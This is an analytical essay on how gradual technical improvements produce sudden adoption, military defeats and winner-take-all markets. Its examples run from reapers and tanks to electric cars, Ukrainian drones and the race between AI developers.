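Suppose a reaper costs $20 a year and saves 0.3 days of work an acre. At a wage of $1.40 a day, it pays for itself on farms with more than about 48 acres of grain. At $1.90, it does so above about 35 acres. David estimated that the actual break-even point fell from about 46 acres around 1850 to about 35 in the mid-1850s, as railway building helped push up wages in the Midwest. Over the same years, the average farm's grain land grew from about 25 acres to 30.

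The average farm was still too small for a reaper to break even, so adoption depended on how many farms were well above the average. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, used the full range of farm sizes in Ontario, and his predicted number of reapers followed the actual path. He found that improvements in the machine mattered most, and that growth in grain acreage mattered more than wages and prices, which David had emphasized. He also found a critical region in which changes in prices or farm size that had previously made little difference suddenly added many buyers. This happens when the break-even farm size falls into the range where most farms lie.

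Alan Olmstead, another economic historian, objected that farmers shared their machines. In *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (1975), he sampled McCormick's sales ledgers and found that 24 per cent of the reapers sold in 1854, and 23 per cent in 1859, were joint purchases. Other owners cut their neighbours' grain for a fee. Three farmers with 20 acres each could together justify buying a machine that was not worthwhile for any one of them.

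Olmstead also cites evidence that reapers were more expensive to own than David assumed. An Illinois committee assumed that they lasted only five years, and one maker's credit terms implied interest of 29 per cent a year. A $135 reaper that lasts five years costs $27 a year before interest, which raises the break-even point in the example to 47 acres even at the higher wage. If so, few farmers could have justified buying a reaper alone, and sharing was essential to the boom of the 1850s.

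Later evidence strengthened this objection. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers. Pomfret had considered renting and cooperation, but found no evidence from Canada that they invalidated his model. Sharing does not remove the threshold, since a group still needs enough grain to make a reaper worth buying. But it makes farm size a poor predictor of who will buy, and adoption can speed up when neighbours learn to cooperate, even if prices and machines stay the same.

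### News or profit?

A rival explanation is that people adopt when they hear about a technology from someone who already has it. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the best-known version in 1969. If *F* is the share of possible users who have adopted,

share adopting per year = (*p* + *q* × *F*) × (1 − *F*).

Here *p* is the yearly chance that someone adopts without the influence of earlier users, for example after seeing an advertisement, and *q* measures that influence. Adoption starts slowly because there are few users to spread the word, then speeds up, and slows again as non-users run out. With typical estimates for consumer goods, about 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*, adoption would take about 9.5 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

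The threshold model produces a wave of the same length if performance per dollar doubles every two years and thresholds have a spread of 1.9 doublings. David shows that the match can be exact. If thresholds follow a log-logistic distribution, which is skewed, and the cost falls at a steady rate, adoption follows the same logistic curve that pure word of mouth produces. A good fit to an S-shaped curve therefore can't show which process produced it. Such curves are also hard to use for forecasting. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of online notes on marketing research, points out that stable estimates of the Bass model require data up to the peak in sales, when the forecast is no longer needed.

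Researchers need other data to separate the two explanations. The most useful data come from periods when outside events stop a price from falling or push it back up. Adoption should then stall if users are waiting for a lower price, but continue if they are learning about the technology by word of mouth. Records of individual users also help, because the people who gain most should adopt first under the threshold model, and the people who know many users should adopt first under the word-of-mouth model. Neighbours who adopt together are weak evidence for word of mouth, since they often share the same soil, wages and shops. An experiment that gives information to randomly chosen villages avoids this problem.

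Surveys can also ask non-users what they know. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed Iowa farmers about hybrid corn in the early 1940s. On average, the farmers had planted the seed about nine years after first hearing of it. They had usually heard of it from a salesman, but they gave more weight to what their neighbours said. So ignorance of the seed was not the main obstacle in Iowa, but farmers still wanted evidence that it would pay on land like theirs.

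### What makes thresholds bunch together

David notes that identical firms would all choose the same adoption date, and only the time needed for installation would spread out the change. Real users differ, but several things can bring their adoption thresholds close together.

Gradual improvement leads to sudden adoption when a new product undercuts a rival that everyone buys at roughly the same price. If most households in a country pay the same electricity tariff, rooftop solar panels become worth buying for many of them at about the same time, once solar power costs less than the tariff. The timing still varies with sunshine, roofs and access to credit.

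A regulation can give many buyers or sellers the same deadline. In 2020 the European Union tightened its limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars, and carmakers that exceeded the limit faced fines. Plug-in cars rose from 3 per cent of new cars in the EU in 2019 to 10.5 per cent in 2020, although batteries became only about 13 per cent cheaper that year. Germany and France also raised their purchase subsidies in 2020, which probably contributed to the increase.

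With network effects, as in a telephone or messaging service, one person's threshold for adopting depends on how many others have adopted. The number of people who end up adopting can then be very sensitive to small differences between people. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. One will riot even if nobody else does, one needs to see 1 other rioter, one needs to see 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins him, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs to see 1 rioter needed to see 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join him.

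Granovetter models a riot as *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r* is the share of the crowd already rioting and *F* is the share whose thresholds are at or below *r*. The riot stops growing when the two shares are equal. In a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, only about 6 people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly all of them riot if it is slightly higher. The average threshold is the same in both cases, so an observer who knew only the average could not predict which crowd would have the larger riot.

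His first example may exaggerate how fragile such chains are. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to who is in the group, and therefore more predictable. Someone who occasionally joins before their threshold is met can bridge a gap that would otherwise end the chain.

A steadily improving technology can combine personal thresholds with network effects. Suppose it is worth *b* doublings more to each user if everyone else has it, and proportionally less if fewer do. With bell-shaped thresholds, use jumps at some point if

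*b* > 2.5 × σ.

If the spread is half a doubling, adoption jumps only if the technology is about 2.4 times as valuable when everyone uses it as when no one does. If the spread is two doublings, it has to be 32 times as valuable. Weaker network effects produce no jump but still speed up adoption in the middle of the curve. At half the critical strength, they double the speed of adoption at the midpoint.

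### Electric cars in China

Electric cars compete directly with petrol cars, so for many buyers the price of a petrol car is a similar threshold. The battery is the most expensive part of an electric car. The research firm BloombergNEF estimates that the average price of a battery pack fell from more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $137 in 2020. The table shows BloombergNEF's later figures alongside the China Passenger Car Association's sales data, which include plug-in hybrids.

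| Year | Plug-in cars as a share of new cars sold in China | Average battery price worldwide, per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6% | $137 |
| 2021 | 15% | $132 |
| 2022 | 28% | $151 |
| 2023 | 36% | $139 |
| 2024 | 48% | $115 |

Battery prices fell 88 per cent in the 2010s, but plug-in cars still reached only 6 per cent of Chinese car sales. Over the next four years, battery prices fell another 16 per cent and the plug-in share rose eightfold. The International Energy Agency estimates that by 2024 two thirds of the electric cars sold in China cost less than comparable petrol cars, even without subsidies. In Germany, where battery-powered cars still cost about 20 per cent more than petrol ones, only about a fifth of new cars were plug-ins.

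This pattern fits a threshold, but battery prices cannot fully explain it, because they rose in 2022, the year the plug-in share grew most. Petrol was expensive that year, and buyers had a reason to hurry because China's national purchase subsidy ended in December. Chinese makers had also brought out many more models and were cutting prices to compete.

Adoption of electric cars rose from 6 to 48 per cent in four years, which was fast but not a jump. If adoption follows a bell curve, that pace implies about seven years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Buyers still differ in how far they drive, how cold their winters are and whether they can charge a car at home.

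These figures also cover only new cars. China's Ministry of Public Security counted about 31 million plug-in and other new-energy vehicles at the end of 2024, or 9 per cent of the cars on the road. Even if every car sold after that had a plug, replacing the other 322 million at around 23 million a year would take about 14 years. Fuel use and exhaust fumes depend on all the cars on the road, so they will change much more slowly than sales.

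## How do gradual improvements in weapons produce sudden defeats?

Even China's quick move to plug-in cars took years, partly because millions of buyers each decided separately. In war, each side's fighting weakens the other. A slightly weaker army loses soldiers and weapons faster, so it has less left for the next fight, and a small difference can grow into a rout within days. Tanks improved gradually for 24 years before Germany used them to defeat France in six weeks.

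### Tanks from 1916 to 1940

British troops first attacked with tanks on the Somme in September 1916. The tanks moved at walking pace, and about a third of them broke down or got stuck before the attack began. Over the next twenty years, the top speed of tanks rose about sixfold, or roughly 10 per cent a year.

| Tank | Year | Top speed | Thickest armour | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I (British) | 1916 | 4 mph | 12 mm | None |
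| Renault FT (French) | 1918 | 5 mph | 22 mm | Almost none |
| Vickers Medium (British) | 1924 | 15 mph | 6 mm | Few |
| SOMUA S35 (French) | 1936 | 25 mph | 47 mm | Mostly in commanders' tanks |
| Panzer III (German) | 1940 | 25 mph | 30 mm | In every tank |

In May 1940 Germany had a clear lead in aircraft but not in tanks. Estimates vary, but these are typical.

| | Germany | France and its allies |
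|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 141 | 135 |
| Artillery guns | 7,378 | 13,974 |
| Tanks | 2,445 | 3,383–4,071 (French only) |
| Aircraft | 5,638 | Under 2,935 |

About three fifths of the German tanks were light Panzer I and II models, which carried only machine guns or a 20 mm cannon. The French SOMUA had thicker armour than any German tank, and its 47 mm gun could destroy all of them. But nearly every German tank had at least a radio receiver, so an officer could redirect a whole company during a fight, while most French crews had to watch for flags or follow their leader. The Panzer III also had three men in its turret, whereas the SOMUA's commander had to aim and fire the gun himself while watching the battlefield and giving orders.

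Germany put its tanks into ten panzer divisions, each with its own motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. France had left more than half of its tanks in small units that supported the infantry along the whole front. Germany sent seven of its panzer divisions through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French defended lightly. On 13 May German aircraft bombed the French positions at Sedan for hours, and infantry then crossed the river Meuse in rubber boats. Tanks followed over a bridge that night and reached the Channel on 20 May, which cut off the British army and the best French divisions in Belgium.

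German command was also faster. German officers gave their subordinates a goal and let them choose how to reach it. Heinz Guderian, who led the corps at Sedan, kept advancing west when his superiors wanted him to wait for the infantry. The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, had no radio at his headquarters, and his orders went by telephone and motorcycle and often arrived too late to matter.

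The French did well when they fought a prepared battle. French infantry and artillery held off two panzer divisions at Gembloux in Belgium on 14 and 15 May. On 17 May Charles de Gaulle attacked Montcornet with over 200 tanks and drove the Germans back, but he had little infantry or air support and had to withdraw.

People later called the German method Blitzkrieg, or lightning war, as if the army had worked it out beforehand. The German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser disputes this in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*. He argues that the result depended on how well each side carried out its plans, some of which commanders made on the spot, and that many German generals expected a disaster. According to Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940*, the preface to his book calls the idea of a planned Blitzkrieg campaign a myth. His emphasis on chance fits what happened at Sedan on the evening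 of 13 May, when French troops behind the front fled from a rumour of German tanks hours before the first tank had crossed the river.

A HistoryNet reviewer summarises Frieser's case as a victory for superior doctrine rather than for German armour, which he calls vastly inferior. Superior doctrine is compatible with improvisation. The German army had no finished plan for defeating France in six weeks, but it had long trained its officers to act on their own, so they could exploit a gap that nobody had predicted. "Vastly inferior" is too strong, though, because it leaves out the German tanks' radios and larger turret crews.

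### Why small advantages grow

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of how one side's losses feed on themselves. Suppose two forces of *A* and *B* units shoot at each other, and each unit can aim at any enemy. Each unit of the first force destroys *α* enemy units an hour, and each unit of the second destroys *β*. Then

d*A*/d*t* = −*β* × *B* and d*B*/d*t* = −*α* × *A*.

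Multiplying the first equation by *αA* and the second by *βB* makes their right-hand sides identical, so the quantity *αA*² − *βB*² never changes during the battle. If the first force wins, it ends with

survivors = √(*A*² − (*β*/*α*) × *B*²).

If 1,000 units fight 800 with equal weapons, the larger force loses 400 units while destroying all 800 of the smaller, leaving √(1,000,000 − 640,000) = 600 survivors. In a battle with swords, where only the front ranks can fight, each side would lose about the same number, so about 200 of the larger force would survive.

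This is called the square law because a force's fighting strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of its numbers. The 800 would need weapons 56 per cent more effective to fight the 1,000 to a draw. When two forces are equal in size, a very small edge in quality decides who wins.

| Advantage in effectiveness, 1,000 units against 1,000 | Winner's survivors | Loser's survivors |
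|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 302 | 0 |
| 25% | 447 | 0 |
| 56% | 600 | 0 |

If one army's weapons improve slowly from 1 per cent worse than its enemy's to 1 per cent better, the model's result changes from total defeat to victory. Concentrating forces matters even more. If 1,000 units fight an equal enemy that has split into two groups of 500, they have 866 units left after beating the first group and 707 after beating the second. Germany gained this kind of advantage by massing its tanks against an army that had spread out its own.

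The model fits real battles badly. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that the square law accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in American troop numbers on Iwo Jima in 1945. But a linear law accounts for 90 per cent and a logarithmic law for 94 per cent, so the data barely distinguish between the three laws. The records also give daily strength for only one side. Researchers have daily figures for both armies in the tank battle of Kursk in 1943, but the basic Lanchester laws fit that battle poorly, even when researchers split it into phases.

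*Lanchester combat models* suggests that we should expect Lanchester's model to match battle records poorly. The model describes constant slaughter without tactics, and nobody keeps accurate records in such conditions. Good records, where they exist, probably describe a series of small separate fights. In real battles, soldiers also take cover, and commanders retreat or send reinforcements.

The fall of France shows another gap in the model. Germany killed fewer than 100,000 French soldiers but captured more than 1.5 million. Most of the French army was defeated by losing its supplies, its orders and its line of retreat, rather than by losing an exchange of fire. The square law helps explain why the Germans won particular fights so heavily, but the wider collapse came from what their tanks could reach after breaking through.

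### The same tanks against better defenders

The Gulf War of 1991 is strong evidence that small differences in weapons don't decide battles by themselves, and that armies can't predict results from equipment lists. A coalition led by the United States sent 795,000 troops to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and lost only 240 to enemy action, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. The best published forecast of casualties was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

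In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects in the Gulf War. He argues that the way an army uses its troops and weapons, which he calls force employment, decides how much damage new technology can do. His main evidence comes from the battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, three American cavalry troops with about 68 armoured vehicles attacked an Iraqi brigade in a sandstorm. They destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

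The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army simulated the battle on a computer, with every tank in its place, then reran it under different conditions. The researchers could correct two Iraqi mistakes. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and their outposts had sent no warning. The researchers could also remove the Americans' thermal sights, which detect heat through dust, and American control of the air, which had led many Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles.

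| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both (the real battle) | Thermal sights and control of the air | 2 |
| None | Both advantages | Almost 50 |
| No warning only | Both advantages | 5 |
| Poor positions only | Both advantages | About 2 |
| Poor positions only | Control of the air only | 39 |
| Both | Control of the air only | 16 |
| Both | Neither | 40 |
| Both | Both advantages, but a badly spread attack formation | More than 25 |

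With both Iraqi mistakes corrected, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles despite their technology. A crew with a thermal sight can see a tank more than a mile away in a sandstorm, but only if some of the tank is above ground. Properly dug-in Iraqi crews would have stayed hidden until the Americans were close enough to use ordinary sights. If the Iraqis made either mistake, however, American technology was enough to destroy them with few losses. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, and that they make much less difference when both sides are skilled.

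The results depend on the Janus simulation, which produced different firing ranges from the real ones when tested against a 1991 field trial. Range is central to Biddle's explanation. However, evidence from outside the simulation also supports the results. US Marines with tanks from the 1960s lost fewer of them than the Army did with its newest model. At the Army's desert training centre in California, highly practised crews playing an enemy with Soviet T-72 tanks usually beat American units in M1A1s.

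Daryl Press, another political scientist, argued that either better technology or better skill would have been enough to win. He pointed to the battle of Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi shells hit M1 tanks without piercing their frontal armour. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that Press had explained why the victory was easy, but not why American losses were unprecedentedly low. He also questioned the example. At least 76 Iraqi T-72s, firing at point-blank range, scored between 4 and 11 hits on American tanks, but they destroyed four M1s with shots to the side or rear. Better gunners would surely have destroyed more, although nobody can say how many.

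### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adopting a new way of fighting takes both enough money to build or buy the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. A rich state may therefore fail to adopt a cheap innovation because its officers would have to give up their old roles. Factory owners similarly had to redesign their buildings before electric motors paid off.

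Aircraft carriers are one of his cases. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but that year it also gave control of naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force. The navy did not fully regain control until 1939 and mostly thought of carriers as scouts and support for its battleships. Japan and the United States built up air forces run by their navies. In April 1941 Japan grouped its large carriers into one fleet, and in December six of them launched about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor, where they sank or damaged all eight American battleships in port. Carriers and aircraft had improved steadily for two decades, and other navies knew about them, but the number that one admiral could send against a single target had increased suddenly.

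The theory's weak point is how it measures an organisation's ability to change. In his chapter on suicide bombing, a cheap tactic that rigid groups find hard to adopt, Horowitz uses a group's age as a sign of rigidity. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, say age is the wrong measure and size would be better. If the choice of measure changes the result, the theory explains past cases more easily than it predicts new ones.

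### Drones in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began with long columns of armoured vehicles. By 2026, some groups of soldiers needed four hours to walk one kilometre because they had to hide from each passing drone, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026). Small drones had improved over those years without any single great leap. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) divides their development into eight phases.

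| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical use at the front | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance, attack, supply, evacuation |
| Range of a common small drone | 8–10 km | 10–15 km |
| Production, both sides together | Thousands | Millions a year |
| Drones' share of casualties | Under 10% | Over 70% |

The range of the same type of drone rose by about half at most, while the share of casualties caused by drones rose at least sevenfold. Two changes explain the difference. From early 2023 both armies used first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target by watching a camera feed, so the same aircraft could find a soldier and kill him. Many of these drones were also cheap, at several hundred dollars each according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). If one in five hits its target, ten of them destroy a vehicle 89 per cent of the time,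 for perhaps $5,000, while a tank costs millions.

Kostiuk and colleagues rely partly on an interview with a Ukrainian drone officer, who has reason to stress the importance of drones. But official Ukrainian figures are similar. According to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026), drones caused about 70 per cent of the Russian losses that Ukraine's General Staff counted in September 2026. Both sides now rarely send tanks near the front, and Ukraine holds parts of it with fewer than ten soldiers a mile.

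So fighting changed abruptly, but neither army collapsed. The front is more than 700 miles long and has barely moved in four years. The square law suggests one reason. If both sides' weapons become three times as deadly, *α* and *β* both triple, and the winner ends up with the same number of survivors. Drones also help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to move, which makes them easy to see. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* dates the deadlock to late 2023, and neither army has been able to gather a large force near the front since then.

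Each side has also copied or countered the other's improvements within months. Russia answered the first drones with jammers on trucks, and Ukrainian crews added stronger antennas. Jammers then shrank from several tons to as little as one kilogram. In 2022, Ukraine experimented with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's signals and can't be jammed, but it struggled to make many. Russia increased its production of these drones in late 2024.

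That modest step contributed to one fairly sudden local defeat. Ukrainian troops had seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Russian fibre-optic drones helped make the Ukrainian position increasingly unsustainable, and the troops withdrew in March 2025. Drones weren't the only cause, since Russia had also brought in many more soldiers, including several thousand from North Korea.

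The advantage has changed hands since then. Russian troops began to slip through gaps in the line in groups of two or three instead of attacking in mass. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Russia took 31 to 34 per cent more territory in 2025 than in 2024. By the spring of 2026, according to the analysis site Re: Russia, Ukraine had regained the advantage with drones that Russian jamming could hardly disrupt, and was hitting supplies 50 to 60 km behind the front. Ukraine has also created a separate branch for drones, and Forces News (2026) reports that Russia has done the same.

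Ukraine's own figures for 2026 suggest how quickly an enemy can absorb a growing number of strikes. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026) gives the monthly counts of verified drone strikes, and Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026) gives the counts of Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones.

| Month, 2026 | Verified drone strikes | Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones |
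|---|---|---|
| January | 105,800 | Almost 30,000 |
| March | 157,200 | Almost 34,000 |
| June | 200,220 | 27,072 |
| September | 255,930 | 32,739 |

Strikes rose by more than 140 per cent, but soldier losses rose by only about 10 per cent. Russian troops may have become harder to find, or Ukrainian pilots may have aimed more often at trucks, depots and ground robots, and hits on these also count as strikes. Units earn points for each verified hit and exchange the points for equipment, so they have a reason to record as many hits as possible.

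France had no time for this kind of adjustment. In June 1940 its new commander, Maxime Weygand, defended villages and woods in depth, and the Germans at first suffered heavy losses. But by then he had fewer than half as many divisions as the Germans. Russia and Ukraine have each had years to replace their losses and change their methods.

Russia's weak point may now be replacing its losses. Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026), a Czech news report, quotes a NATO official who put Russia's losses in 2026 at 455,000 and its new recruits at 415,000, the first time recruitment had fallen short. If that continued, the front could still give way quickly after years of barely moving. Russia could also fill the gap by conscripting more men. The official said Moscow was preparing for this but had not yet decided.

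## When does a small lead in performance become a large gap in rewards?

If most buyers prefer a slightly better product and its seller can serve every buyer, that seller can take nearly all the income, even if the weaker product gets no worse. Under Lanchester's law, by contrast, a small edge in battle grows because the weaker army has less left to fight with.

### Superstars

The economist Sherwin Rosen set out this argument in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) to explain why the best performers earned so much more than the next best, when most listeners could barely hear the difference. A summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis gives his two conditions. First, a worse product is a poor substitute for a better one, since several mediocre concerts do not add up to a great one. Second, a seller can serve more buyers at little extra cost. A singer works no harder on a recording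 that sells a million copies than on one that sells a thousand.

Suppose buyers pay in proportion to quality *q*, and a seller supplies η per cent more when the price rises by 1 per cent. Income after the cost of serving buyers is then proportional to

*q*^(1 + η).

A surgeon can do only so many operations a year, so η is close to 0 and a surgeon who is 10 per cent better earns about 10 per cent more. If η is 1, being 10 per cent better raises earnings by 21 per cent. If copies are so cheap to make that η is 10, it multiplies earnings by 1.1¹¹, which is nearly 3.

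In this example, better sellers earn more mainly because they sell more. Perri (2014) makes the same point about Rosen's model in *Substitution and superstars*. He says the model does not need the condition about poor substitutes to produce this result.

The economist Moshe Adler doubts that stars need to be more talented than their rivals. In *Stardom and Talent* (2005), he notes that economists disagree about how talent and success are related. He argues that people enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can discuss it with others, so they gather around whoever is already popular, and luck can determine who becomes the star. Rosen's and Adler's theories differ most when someone better comes along. In Rosen's model the newcomer takes the market, but in Adler's the old star may keep it.

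### From quality to market share

Economists often estimate market shares with a formula in which each seller's share depends exponentially on quality:

share of seller *i* = exp(*q*ᵢ / τ) / sum of exp(*q*ⱼ / τ) over all sellers *j*.

The sensitivity term τ stands for everything besides quality that makes buyers choose differently, such as taste, habit and ignorance. A small τ means buyers respond strongly to quality. With two sellers, the better one gets these shares under the formula.

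| Lead in quality | Leader's share if τ = 1 | Leader's share if τ = 0.5 | Leader's share if τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 units | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 1 unit | 73% | 88% | 98% |

With a lead of one unit, the market splits 73 to 27 when τ is 1 and 98 to 2 when it is 0.25. Profits can differ more than sales, because both sellers have to pay to develop a product. If the market is worth $10 billion a year and each seller spends $2.5 billion a year on development, a 73 to 27 split leaves one with a profit of $4.8 billion and the other with $0.2 billion. At 98 to 2, the weaker seller loses money every year and will probably leave the market.

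Sellers who are behind can also cut their prices. If buyers value the discount as much as one unit of quality, the market in the example goes back to 50–50.

### What widens the gap, and what narrows it

Network effects, which can make the adoption of a technology jump, also widen the gap between rival sellers. Suppose a product is worth *n* units more if everyone uses it than if nobody does. With two sellers, an even split becomes unstable when

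*n* > 2τ.

Above that point, even a tiny lead tips the market towards one seller. Below it, network effects still enlarge the leader's share. When *n* equals τ, for example, they about double the effect of a small quality lead on market share.

User data can have a similar effect if the seller with the most users learns fastest how to improve. Patents and contests turn a small lead into an all-or-nothing result. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. Bell got the patent, and his company dominated the American telephone business until its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894.

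Several things can keep a small lead from becoming a large gap in rewards. Buyers may use two suppliers at once, which is cheap with software but expensive with factories. Rivals may copy the leader within months. The leader may be unable to serve everyone who wants the product, and buyers may want different things.

Web search is a well-measured example of a market with strong amplifiers. In August 2024 an American judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly. He found that its share of US search queries had risen from about 80 per cent in 2009 to about 90 per cent in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing had about 6 per cent. Google learns from what people click, and the judge found that it collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in over 17 years. Google also paid companies such as Apple $26.3 billion in 2021, largely to be the default search engine.

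By the formula, a split of 90 to 6 implies a quality lead of 2.7 times τ. In an experiment published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American Google users to use Bing for two weeks. About a third of those who accepted then chose to keep it, and a split of 67 to 33 implies a lead of only 0.7 times τ. That estimate is probably too low, because people who accept such an offer may like Google less than most users do, and some may have kept Bing out of inertia. But the gap between the two estimates suggests that much of Google's share came from defaults, habit and users' low opinion of a rival they had not tried.

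### The race between AI developers

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from March 2023. By Epoch AI's count, 17 more models took the lead between then and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Many of those models replaced an earlier one from the same company. Epoch AI's release dates and scores show that the lead passed between companies nine times from February 2024 to June 2026, five of them since the start of 2025.

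| Date | New leader | Margin over the previous leader | Time until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2.0 points | 16 days |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 2.4 points | 216 days |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 2.8 points | 23 days |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 2.0 points | 180 days |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.8 points | Still ahead at the end of July |

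OpenAI led on about 80 per cent of the days between February 2024 and June 2026, so the race was less even than it looks from the number of times the lead changed. But the leads were small. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so they equal three to ten weeks of progress. The latest lead is within the margin of error, and in another edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.

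Imitators are also close behind. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

Four months is a low estimate of the lag because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap of 8 points would take about seven months to close at the frontier's usual pace. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, since open models do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release all their models.

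A lag of four to seven months still makes it hard for a company to keep profiting from a single successful model. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, and doubted that any company could keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability. The economist Brad DeLong goes further in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*. He argues that if the top model's edge over the rest has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, the market is no longer "winner-take-all", and the money will go to firms that build useful systems around a customer's data. The percentages are hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero, and spending data only partly support his conclusion.

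### Who gets paid

The best public data on spending come from Ramp, an American company that provides business payment cards and can see what its customers buy. About 10 per cent of these customers were paying Anthropic at the start of 2025, and about 20 per cent a year later. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German stock-market article, reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, by 34.4 to 32.3 per cent. OpenAI led the capabilities index throughout that month, and Anthropic did not take the lead until June.

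Anthropic's lead among paying firms has since doubled, from 2.1 to 4.2 percentage points. By the autumn Anthropic had 44.8 per cent of firms and OpenAI had 40.6 per cent. Both had gained since April, so Anthropic's growth did not depend on taking customers from OpenAI.

Many firms pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp's figures for September 2026, quoted by the newsletter Big Technology, show 55.9 per cent of firms paying for AI, 43.8 per cent paying Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paying OpenAI. The last two shares add up to 28.5 points more than the first, so at least 28.5 per cent of firms, or about half of those paying for AI, paid both.

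Spending is more concentrated. In the week to 15 November 2026, Anthropic received 58.7 per cent of what Ramp's customers spent on tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models, and OpenAI received 37.2 per cent. All other suppliers, including Google, whose models had twice led the index in 2025, shared about 4 per cent. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) finds that 1 per cent of firms provide 80 per cent of the two leaders' revenue, so a few large customers could change these shares quickly.

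One explanation is that the index measures something different from what businesses buy. Writing software is a large part of the market, and a company can lead there without leading on a general index. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies have 70 per cent of that market and that one company's assistant has more than half. This is a thin news report, but the formula would produce this pattern if programmers were much more sensitive to quality than other buyers.

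Limited computing capacity may also spread customers across developers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them. A developer that runs short of chips has to turn customers away or raise prices, and some of those customers will go to a rival.

The evidence suggests that performance is closely contested while sales are highly concentrated, with two companies leading rather than one. Falling prices also point to competition. In Ramp's data, the average price of a token fell by about 21 per cent in six weeks in the autumn of 2026. But Ramp's customers include many technology firms and start-ups, so they are not representative of American business as a whole, and card payments may not include some of what large firms buy through cloud contracts with Google and others.

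### When the prize is power

Some people think that a lead of a few months in AI could give a company or country power that nobody could challenge, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. This takes more than winning a superstar market, where the losing seller can still improve its product and win customers back. For the lead to be decisive, the leader has to turn it into something rivals can't resist, such as weapons or control of their computers, before they catch up or copy or steal its methods.

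How much a lead in time is worth also depends on the speed of progress. If an ability doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader

2^(*L* / *T*)

times as capable. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If ability doubles every year, a seven-month lead makes the leader 1.5 times as capable. If AI sped up its own development so much that ability doubled every month, the same lead would be worth a factor of 128. The strategic argument therefore usually assumes that the leader can use its AI to improve its AI, and that its rivals can't do the same soon enough.

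The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, about seven times as long as the average Chinese lag in AI. It was not decisive, partly because the United States had so few bombs. A developer could copy an AI system much faster than anyone could build bombs, but it would still need chips to run the copies.

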